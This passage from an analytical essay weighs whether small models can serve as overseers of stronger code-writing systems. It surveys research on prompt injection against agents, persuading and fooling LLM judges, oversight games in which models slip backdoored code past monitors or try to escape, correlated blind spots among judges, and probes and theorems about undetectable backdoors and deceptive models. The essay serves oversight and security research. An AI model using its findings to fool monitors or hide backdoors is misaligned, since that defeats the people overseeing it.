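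Neither size nor ability guarantees that an attacking model will succeed, though. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which four reasoning models tried to jailbreak nine targets. One of the attackers, Qwen3 235B, usually failed, often because it told the target what it was planning. Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant target, giving answers with the highest harm rating on only 2.9% of the test items.

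A company that chooses a weak overseer to avoid scheming may therefore make it easier for the stronger system to manipulate its reviewer. Researchers told the attackers in these experiments to attack, so the results don't show how often a code-writing model would try this on its own. An outsider could still use a strong model to write the hostile text.

### Injected instructions in finished products

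The largest test of prompt injection was a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The tasks included reviewing proposed code changes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it, which is close to what an attacker would want from a compromised overseer.

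All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the cheapest model, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. These results are only suggestive evidence about size, because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' parameter counts and Haiku was the only one that reasoned before answering. Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, even though it comes from a cheaper line.

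Differences between developers were larger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%. Kimi K2 scored about the same on graduate-level science questions, but its rate was 4.8%. Across all the models, the correlation between that science score and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, also found little consistent relationship between capability and robustness.

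As with backdoors, small chances add up over repeated attempts. Over 50 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once against Haiku and 22% against Opus. Attackers learn from their failures, so the real figures could be higher. But the competition gave attackers more information than they usually have, including the whole conversation before the attack, so its success rates would overstate those in ordinary use.

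More recent tests haven't settled the effect of size. *INFUSE* (2026) found that injected instructions compromised 19.6% of attack runs on average across 19 models, but that average doesn't show whether size mattered. *CAVEAT* (2026) measured how often shopping agents bought the best product when a website tried to steer them elsewhere, which is closer to salesmanship than to a jailbreak. At a low reasoning setting, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.6 bought the best product 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored 0%, so size clearly helped only in the newer generation. More reasoning also raised the largest GPT-5.6 model's score from 51.7% to 90%.

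### Judges that read persuasive work

An overseer's work is most like that of a judge model, which grades what another model has written. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 judges incorrect solutions to math problems, with and without sentences meant to persuade them. All 14 were vulnerable to the persuasion, and larger judges weren't substantially better at resisting it.

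The effect of size depended on the kind of persuasion. With Qwen2.5 models as judges, sentences suggesting that the judge had approved similar work before raised scores by an average of about 2.4% at 14 billion parameters and 4.0% at 72 billion. Appeals for sympathy raised the smaller judge's scores by about 0.8% but lowered the larger one's by 1.7%. These changes are small on a five-point scale, so they would matter mostly for borderline decisions.

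Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger failure. They asked judges whether responses matched the correct answer to a question, but the responses contained no solution. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses on one set of general questions.

| Judge | Parameters | Empty responses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 9.0% |
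| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5, after targeted training | 7 billion | 0.0% |

The larger judge did worse in both families. This may be because a capable judge works out its own answer and then confuses it with the one it is marking. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that judges made far fewer of these mistakes when they couldn't see the question. But larger judges aren't always worse, since OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1% of the empty responses.

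The targeted training used 160,000 graded responses and 20,000 empty ones labelled as wrong. It almost eliminated the failure on all five sets of questions, and the judge still agreed closely with human graders. This training therefore made a small judge much less vulnerable to the trick than an ordinary judge ten times its size.

### What remains of the case for small overseers

The inability argument survives all this, because it covers only scheming, but low ability offers no dependable protection against manipulation by others.

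A narrower argument supports small overseers trained for one job. Adversarial training takes less compute on a small model, and the 7-billion-parameter judge shows how well targeted training can work. An overseer that reads each change once and never replies to the author also faces fewer kinds of attack than a chatbot, because nobody can manipulate it over a long conversation.

Such training protects mainly against attacks like those it covered. Wang and colleagues trained three small models against the attack that uses elaborate instructions, and the average success rate of all 12 attack methods fell from 58% to 10%. The elaborate-instruction attack stopped working, but two others that reword requests to sound natural or persuasive still succeeded about 20% of the time. They also tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that screens requests for other models. It roughly halved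 the success rate of most attacks but reduced the elaborate-instruction attack's success rate by only 2%.

The software company's download is also vulnerable because it is an altered copy of a public model. An attacker could practise on the original in private and submit hostile text only once it works there. A failed attempt on the company's own model would give the overseer a chance to raise an alarm. This advantage comes from keeping the model private, not from its size, and the company would lose it by publishing the weights.

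The company can measure the risk by planting each bug in two versions of a change, one with ordinary comments and one with comments designed to mislead the overseer. Suppose the small overseer finds 70% of the bugs in the ordinary versions and 65% in the misleading ones, while the large overseer finds 85% and 60%. The large one is better except under attack, so the choice would depend on how often the company expects someone to try to mislead it.

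## Whether a small overseer can catch a stronger model's errors and deceptions

A weakness of trials with planted bugs is that people wrote the bugs. In actual use, the overseer has to find a stronger model's mistakes, and perhaps its deceptions, and these may be much harder to see.

Relying on the inability argument makes this worse because a company then chooses an overseer for being weak. The overseer must be weak enough to rule out scheming but capable enough to catch most of what would make it useful. The level at which scheming becomes possible stays fixed, but the ability the job requires rises whenever the company replaces its code-writing system with a better one, so an overseer that meets both requirements today may not next year.

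### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They scored both with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is d points lower than Houdini's, its chance of winning is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

For three sizes of gap, this gives:

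- 100 points: 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.25) ≈ 36%
- 200 points: 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5) ≈ 24%
- 400 points: 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues also studied how that skill depends on general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the relationship to differ from game to game. Slightly more intelligence wouldn't help a toddler who can't play chess at all, and no amount would help one perfect player of noughts and crosses beat another. Between those extremes, ability might help a lot or a little, and it might help the deceiver more than the overseer. They therefore fitted two curves for each game, one for Guards and one for Houdinis.

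Suppose an overseer and a deceiver of equal general ability are evenly matched, and 400 extra points of general ability add only 100 points of skill at deceiving. The weaker overseer would then win 36% of the time, instead of the 9% it would win if all 400 points carried over.

Up to 14 models played each game, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o.

| Game | The overseer's task | Does a more capable deceiver do better? | Does a more capable overseer do better? |
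| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer | Yes | Yes, and by more |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | No | Yes |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program hides a flaw | Yes, by a lot | Slightly |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | No | Yes |

Backdoor Code is the closest to the software company's problem. Houdini had to alter a working program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input of Houdini's choice, without the Guard flagging it. More capable Houdinis won more often only because they more often wrote a flaw that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. More capable Guards did only slightly better, which is somewhat reassuring for a company with a small overseer.

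The test was fairly easy, though. Engels and colleagues say that the flaws were often obvious to people, and real attacks can spread across several files. Under the game's rules, a Guard that flagged every program would also never lose, but a real reviewer that did this would be useless.

### A chain of overseers

If an overseer is too weak to check a system directly, a company could try to work up to it in stages. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If that model passes, the company trusts it and uses it to check an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply together each stage's probability of success.

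Splitting oversight into nested steps lowers the overall chance of success in a game where the roles are evenly matched at equal ability and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Each shorter step is more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. With a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points both succeed about 6% of the time (24% × 24%), and four steps of 100 points all succeed less than 2% of the time.

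Now suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability. A single step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each and wins 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52%. In this example nesting helps a little, and only because the game already favoured the overseer.

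For each of the four games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

These are projections that extend the fitted lines beyond the tested models and assume that neither role ever reaches a plateau. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so nobody observed a gap of 400. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% comes from the extrapolation.

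Multiplying the stages' success rates also assumes that the stages are independent. The real success rate would be lower if one deceptive model got through and then helped the next, and higher if a company could catch a mistake at a later stage. Finally, the researchers told the models to deceive, and a model playing a role may deceive more or less skilfully than one with its own reasons. The figures are a good argument against assuming that nested oversight works, but they are too speculative to use as estimates of how often it would fail.

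### Honest mistakes by stronger models

A strong model's errors can get past a weak overseer even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 other questions. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B has less than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5 72B, so a company judging by size would have expected the overseer to catch most of its errors.

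Weaker models tended to make errors that were easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often missed a case early and then reasoned consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer.

GPT-4o was not much better than Qwen2.5 7B at filtering answers from strong models, because neither helped much. Filtering raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points at most, so the small gap between the two is not a point in favour of small overseers.

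*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test. It used 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps, and 29 models then marked the same steps. The table gives *balanced accuracy* for some of these models, which is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. Guessing would score 50%.

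| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 65.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 72.6% |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 86.5% |

The worst checkers failed by accepting almost every step, which is the failure a company would fear in an overseer. Size was a poor guide to which models would fail. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model beat every larger open model in the table except OpenAI's own larger one, and Qwen3 did no better at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. The ranking roughly followed how well the models could solve such problems themselves.

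Llama 3.3 70B is a difficult case for the inability argument. In Pham's experiments it readily deceived other models in games, yet here it did barely better than guessing. These results suggest that a model can learn to deceive before it learns to check difficult work, although they don't show that Llama is above the ceiling. If models do learn in that order, there may be no suitable gap between the floor and the ceiling for that work.

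In the table, gpt-oss-20B is the best candidate for a model in the gap, but nobody in these studies tested whether it could scheme. It also did well partly because it could reason at length. On a stricter measure that penalises accepting everything, it scored 60 at its lowest reasoning setting and 71 at its highest. A majority vote of up to 16 quick answers was barely better than one quick answer. Limiting an overseer's reasoning as a precaution against scheming would therefore take away much of this skill.

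### Giving a weak judge some help

A weak judge might do better if another model pointed out possible mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was right. In some runs, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and gave its own view.

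The critic raised the judge's score in three pairs by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two pairs. Most of the improvement came from judges that stopped endorsing wrong answers. Among the three judges whose sizes are public, the one with 35 billion parameters benefited and those with 4 billion and 20 billion did not.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges did much less of their own checking once they had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could cheaply test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It could also save money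 by asking for a single critique, which worked as well as a longer exchange.

An overseer can make more mistakes when it hears only from the model under review. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, even when those advisers argued for the wrong answer, and became less accurate as a result. The software company should therefore be wary of letting its code-writing system explain its changes to a weak overseer unless another model can object. A good objection would include something the overseer can test, such as an input that makes the program fail.

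### Second opinions and shared blind spots

The company could also use several overseers, in the hope that one would notice what another missed. This works less well if they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that two overseers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bugs, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

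If two reviewers each miss 10% of bugs and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), only 1% of bugs get past both. If ρ is 0.56, about 6% do, so the second reviewer catches less than half as many of the bugs the first one missed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that 0.56 correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models which of two answers was better. It is the average among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Between leading models and five open ones with at most 9 billion parameters, the correlation was only 0.07.

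This is a weaker argument for a small second overseer than it looks, because flagging changes at random would work almost as well. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so suppose one misses 35% of bugs. Paired with a large overseer that misses 10%, it would leave only 4.5% of bugs undetected, compared with 6% for two large overseers. Replacing the small model with a process that flags half of all changes at random would leave 5% undetected. Both methods would also raise many false alarms. If the small model is also wrong about 35% of harmless changes, it would raise more than 1,000 false alarms a day on 3,000 changes.

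Voting would reduce the false alarms but also lose some of the benefit. In the same experiments, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six leading and five small models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did slightly better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

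9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and chose to include sentences on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

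The best single judge did about as well as Kohli's whole panel, or better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result for panels on product data, where 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones but still beat every individual judge. Errors were more alike within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another from a family already on the panel.

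More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models.

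Judges tend to give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes as they do, and Goel and colleagues found this tendency was stronger in smaller judges. After controlling for the judged model's actual accuracy, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to that model was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. A small overseer can therefore give a useful second opinion on a model whose mistakes differ from its own, but it may be especially lenient towards one that makes the same mistakes.

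Models' blind spots may differ more on work closer to the software company's. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when leading models judged the work of coding agents, GPT-5.4 tended to invent extra requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. The company would have to measure the overlap for its own candidate models by planting bugs and counting how many both miss.

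### When checking is easier than doing

Defenders of small overseers can reply that checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding the prime factors of a huge number is very hard, but multiplying them together to check the answer is easy. If code and proofs are also much easier to check than to write, an overseer could be far weaker than the system it checks.

A small overseer can check a stronger model's work on some tasks. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are easy to run and hold up when a model tries to exploit them exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. A proof checker, for example, is a simple program that tests whether each step follows from the rules. It needs no intelligence, however clever the proof's author was.

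For proofs in ordinary language, the evidence is much weaker. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mark their own solutions, and each marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the author. But beating that share is a low bar. If 60% of the steps are right, a checker that approves everything will mark 60% of them correctly. And because each model checked itself, we can learn little from this test about weaker checkers, most of which did badly on the same solutions.

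One reason is that models often check an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in 39% of cases where a checker wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. A checker that works this way has to be able to do the task itself, which removes most of the advantage of checking over solving.

Results for factual questions conflict. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that models can check facts more easily than they can recall them. It also acknowledges an earlier study that found no such difference and another that found tasks on which models produce answers better than they check them.

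A company can make checking easier by changing how the overseer works. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why even a copy of a model can catch the original's errors. The copy can compare several attempts, check one claim at a time by looking up a source or redoing a calculation, and follow a checklist based on past failures. A small overseer could use the same methods, and the software company could also let it run the code.

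Running a program reliably shows what it does with a particular input, but it's much less useful for finding deliberate sabotage. The flaws in Backdoor Code passed all the original tests and appeared only on an input their author had chosen. Even a small overseer can confirm such a flaw in a second if it has that input. Without it, the overseer has to understand the program well enough to guess where a flaw might be, or search a vast number of possible inputs.

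## Whether small models can be checked by looking inside them

Engineers can look for a flaw in a program's code even if they can't guess which input triggers it. A company might hope to check its overseer model the same way. If it could read the model like code, it wouldn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger to find the backdoor, and it could detect a model that behaved well only during tests. Some people trust small models for this reason, since a model with fewer parts ought to be easier to understand.

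A model's parameters mean nothing to a person who reads them one at a time. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally, usually start with *activations*, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They try to work out what these numbers represent and how each set produces the next.

### Probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which researchers also used to measure test awareness. A probe might find a direction in a model's activations that separates French prompts from German ones. That would show that the activations differ between the two languages, but not whether the model uses the difference.

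A *circuit* is a group of components that together carry out one task. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how it does this by replacing the outputs of its 144 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and recording how each change affected the prediction.

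Five people, including Buck Shlegeris, worked largely by hand to find a circuit of 26 attention heads that handles a single pattern of English grammar. Some heads respond to a name that has already appeared, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the name that remains. With every other head's output held at its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads copied it instead, so disabling a component doesn't always reveal what it does.

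*Sparse autoencoders* are a response to an early difficulty, which was that many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations using a large dictionary of *features*:

activations ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Training favours accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so almost every f is zero. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the model processed a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of it. When the researchers turned that feature up far beyond its normal range, the model generated statements that it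 was the bridge.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

These methods still work on large models, but the explanations are less complete. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it selects the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Using standard techniques, they found a small set of components that produce the letter. They proposed that some of the attention heads track an answer's position in the list. This explanation held up well when the answers had their usual labels, but only partly when the labels were random letters.

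Anthropic's dictionaries covered much more of a model's behaviour, in less depth. They reproduced at least 65% of the variation in one layer's activations. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when a researcher replaces one layer's activations with the best available reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolation, and dictionaries have improved since, but such a large loss of ability shows that the reconstruction left out a lot of what the model was doing.

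In 2025 Anthropic published *attribution graphs* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, the software company would need more than 1,100 full-time people to check 3,000 code changes a day, and code changes are usually much longer than those prompts.

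Researchers can explain a narrow behaviour in a commercial model quite well when they choose it in advance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. When a sentence suggested the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced this largely to one feature connected with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. The result is preliminary, but a model giving wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly is close to what a company fears in an overseer.

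### Models built to be understood

Developers could also change the design of a model to make it easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was not. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since nearly all of their parameters are nonzero.)

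The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task needed only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

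The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple. One of them tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unseen failure is a much harder test of an explanation than fitting examples the researchers already have, and a company would want an inspection of its overseer to allow such predictions.

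When Gao and colleagues increased a model's total parameters but kept the number of nonzero ones the same, the model became more capable and, contrary to what defenders of small models would expect, easier to interpret. A larger model has more room to represent concepts separately.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters one at a time. This was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model included for comparison. Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters and is less than a hundredth the size of the software company's download, so its small size did not make its parameters readable.

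The drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Training an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the same ratio held at that scale, a sparse equivalent would take at least 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as the company's 400-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable.

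### Explaining one behaviour and ruling out another

Even a perfect explanation of how an overseer flags one kind of bug would not show that it has no backdoor. The explanation only has to cover the components that produce that behaviour, whereas a researcher ruling out a hidden behaviour has to account for everything else the model could do, on inputs nobody has thought of.

The quotation-mark circuit shows how different these tasks are. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The explanation doesn't cover the other 32, though they may well be harmless. In the list-nesting circuit, the main channels have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, and somebody looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples.

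A high score for completeness doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers usually calculate it on ordinary text. If an explanation accounts for 99.9% of an overseer's behaviour on a million normal code changes, a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them would not change the score. Similarly, Bushnaq points out that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still reduce the model's average performance only slightly. Anthropic found that its dictionaries were less likely to have features for concepts that were rare in the training data, and attackers choose rare triggers.

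Small models are easier to search exhaustively because they have fewer components. If the work grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a complete account of the 8-billion-parameter model would take a fiftieth as much work as one of the larger model. But nobody has produced a complete account even of GPT-2 small, which has about a sixty-fifth as many parameters as the smaller candidate and is far too weak to review code.

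### What probes find in backdoored models

A probe is more practical because it doesn't need a complete explanation. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on the models from its *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which wrote flawed code or otherwise misbehaved when a trigger was present. The researchers recorded each model's activations as it answered a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with yes and then with no. They used the difference as a direction along which to score other prompts. The scores predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the researchers built the probe without examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

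This result is impressive, but it doesn't let a company declare a model clean before using it. The score rises only when the trigger is present, so scanning the model with ordinary prompts will reveal nothing unusual. A probe is more useful as an alarm that runs whenever the overseer does. Anthropic's researchers also warned that the way they planted the backdoors might have made the signal unusually easy to find.

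I think a probe like this would work better against trust failures than against planted blind spots, because it depends on a difference between the activity associated with dangerous behaviour and with normal behaviour. An overseer that recognises a bug and conceals it may well produce that difference. But an overseer that a stranger has trained to see nothing wrong with a certain kind of bug may process that bug exactly as it processes harmless code.

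Probes can also work on fairly large models. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across their tests. They still considered the probes inadequate as a robust defence. None of these experiments planted the same backdoor in models of several sizes to compare how easily a probe could find it. The closest comparison, for test awareness, showed no consistent trend with size.

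In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components behind bad behaviour in a small model. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and all three became misaligned on other subjects. For each copy, they found the average difference in activations between misaligned and acceptable answers. They then put the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned copy into the original model, and measured how far this pushed the original's activations in the misaligned direction.

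Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies. If each copy's top five were drawn at random from the 368 candidates, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be less than 0.001. That figure is too low, because heads in some layers were more likely to make the lists than others, but coincidence is still a poor explanation. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

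| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement removed most of the misalignment in two copies and less than half of it in the third. The final test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and the researchers don't claim to have found the whole circuit. Because every copy came from one model, the study can't show whether such heads would be harder to find in a larger one.

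The software company could try something similar, because the stranger's download is an altered copy of a public model. However, Haseeb and Tahir also had examples of misaligned answers, so they knew what to look for. The company could compare the two models and see which components had changed most, but without an example of the planted behaviour, it couldn't tell a malicious change from an ordinary one.

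### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might not be enough against a sufficiently careful attacker. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their definition works like a game. An examiner receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to say which it is. The examiner's advantage is:

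advantage = P(answers "backdoored" when the model has a backdoor) − P(answers "backdoored" when it has none)

An examiner's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner has more than a negligible advantage. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that length.

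One of their theorems covers examiners who can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. It applies to any classifier, whatever its size or design, as long as secure digital signatures exist. Such an examiner can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

Another theorem, much narrower in scope, covers examiners who can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. This is the one that matters for interpretability. It applies to a simple type of model trained by a method called random Fourier features, not to transformers, and it assumes that a problem related to the geometry of lattices is hard to solve. The models it covers are far simpler than any language model, and people would normally expect them to be the easiest to inspect. Simplicity alone therefore can't guarantee that an examiner will find a backdoor.

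In 2024 Draguns and colleagues applied related ideas to transformers, describing backdoors that a defender can't set off without the attacker's trigger, even with full access to the parameters. Such a backdoor might still be detectable in other ways, but a defender couldn't expose it by searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour.

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind these theorems. Faster algorithms could in principle refute these assumptions, but most progress in algorithms would not. If a new method were faster than today's but still not efficient in the sense defined above, the attacker would only need to choose a longer key. Breaking one signature scheme would not be enough either, because the first theorem needs only one secure scheme to exist. If someone found an efficient solution to the lattice problem, the theorem about examiners who see everything would no longer apply,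 but that alone would not rule out the one about examiners who see only inputs and outputs.

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors are possible, but they don't show that backdoors in real models are undetectable, and Anthropic's probes worked well on the backdoors they were tested on. Goldwasser and colleagues later showed that, for some simple kinds of function, a defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The theorems also assume an examiner who receives a finished model. A company that trained the model itself, or reran part of the training from good records, also has evidence from the training process.

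### From full explanation to practical tools

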